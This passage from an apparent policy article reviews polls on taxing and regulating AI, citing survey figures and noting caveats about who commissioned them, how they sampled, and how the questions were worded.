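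Polls suggest that taxing AI is popular, though organisations with a stake in the results commissioned much of the evidence. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 survey for Project 270, in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June survey for Working Families Power, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to pay for help to workers. Both samples leave out much of the country, and respondents to the second survey were told about the replaced workers and the help for workers before they were asked about the tax.

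Support for rules is similar, with 66% favoring more regulation of AI in the Navigator Research poll mentioned earlier. In September Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter rules, compiled other surveys under the title *Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately*. Because the questions and samples differ, a gap of two or three points between support for taxes and support for rules isn't meaningful, and a person can want both. One word changed Republicans' answers so much in the airline experiment that, to find out whether voters object to the charge or only to its name, a pollster would have to describe the same levy to everyone and call it a tax for half of them.
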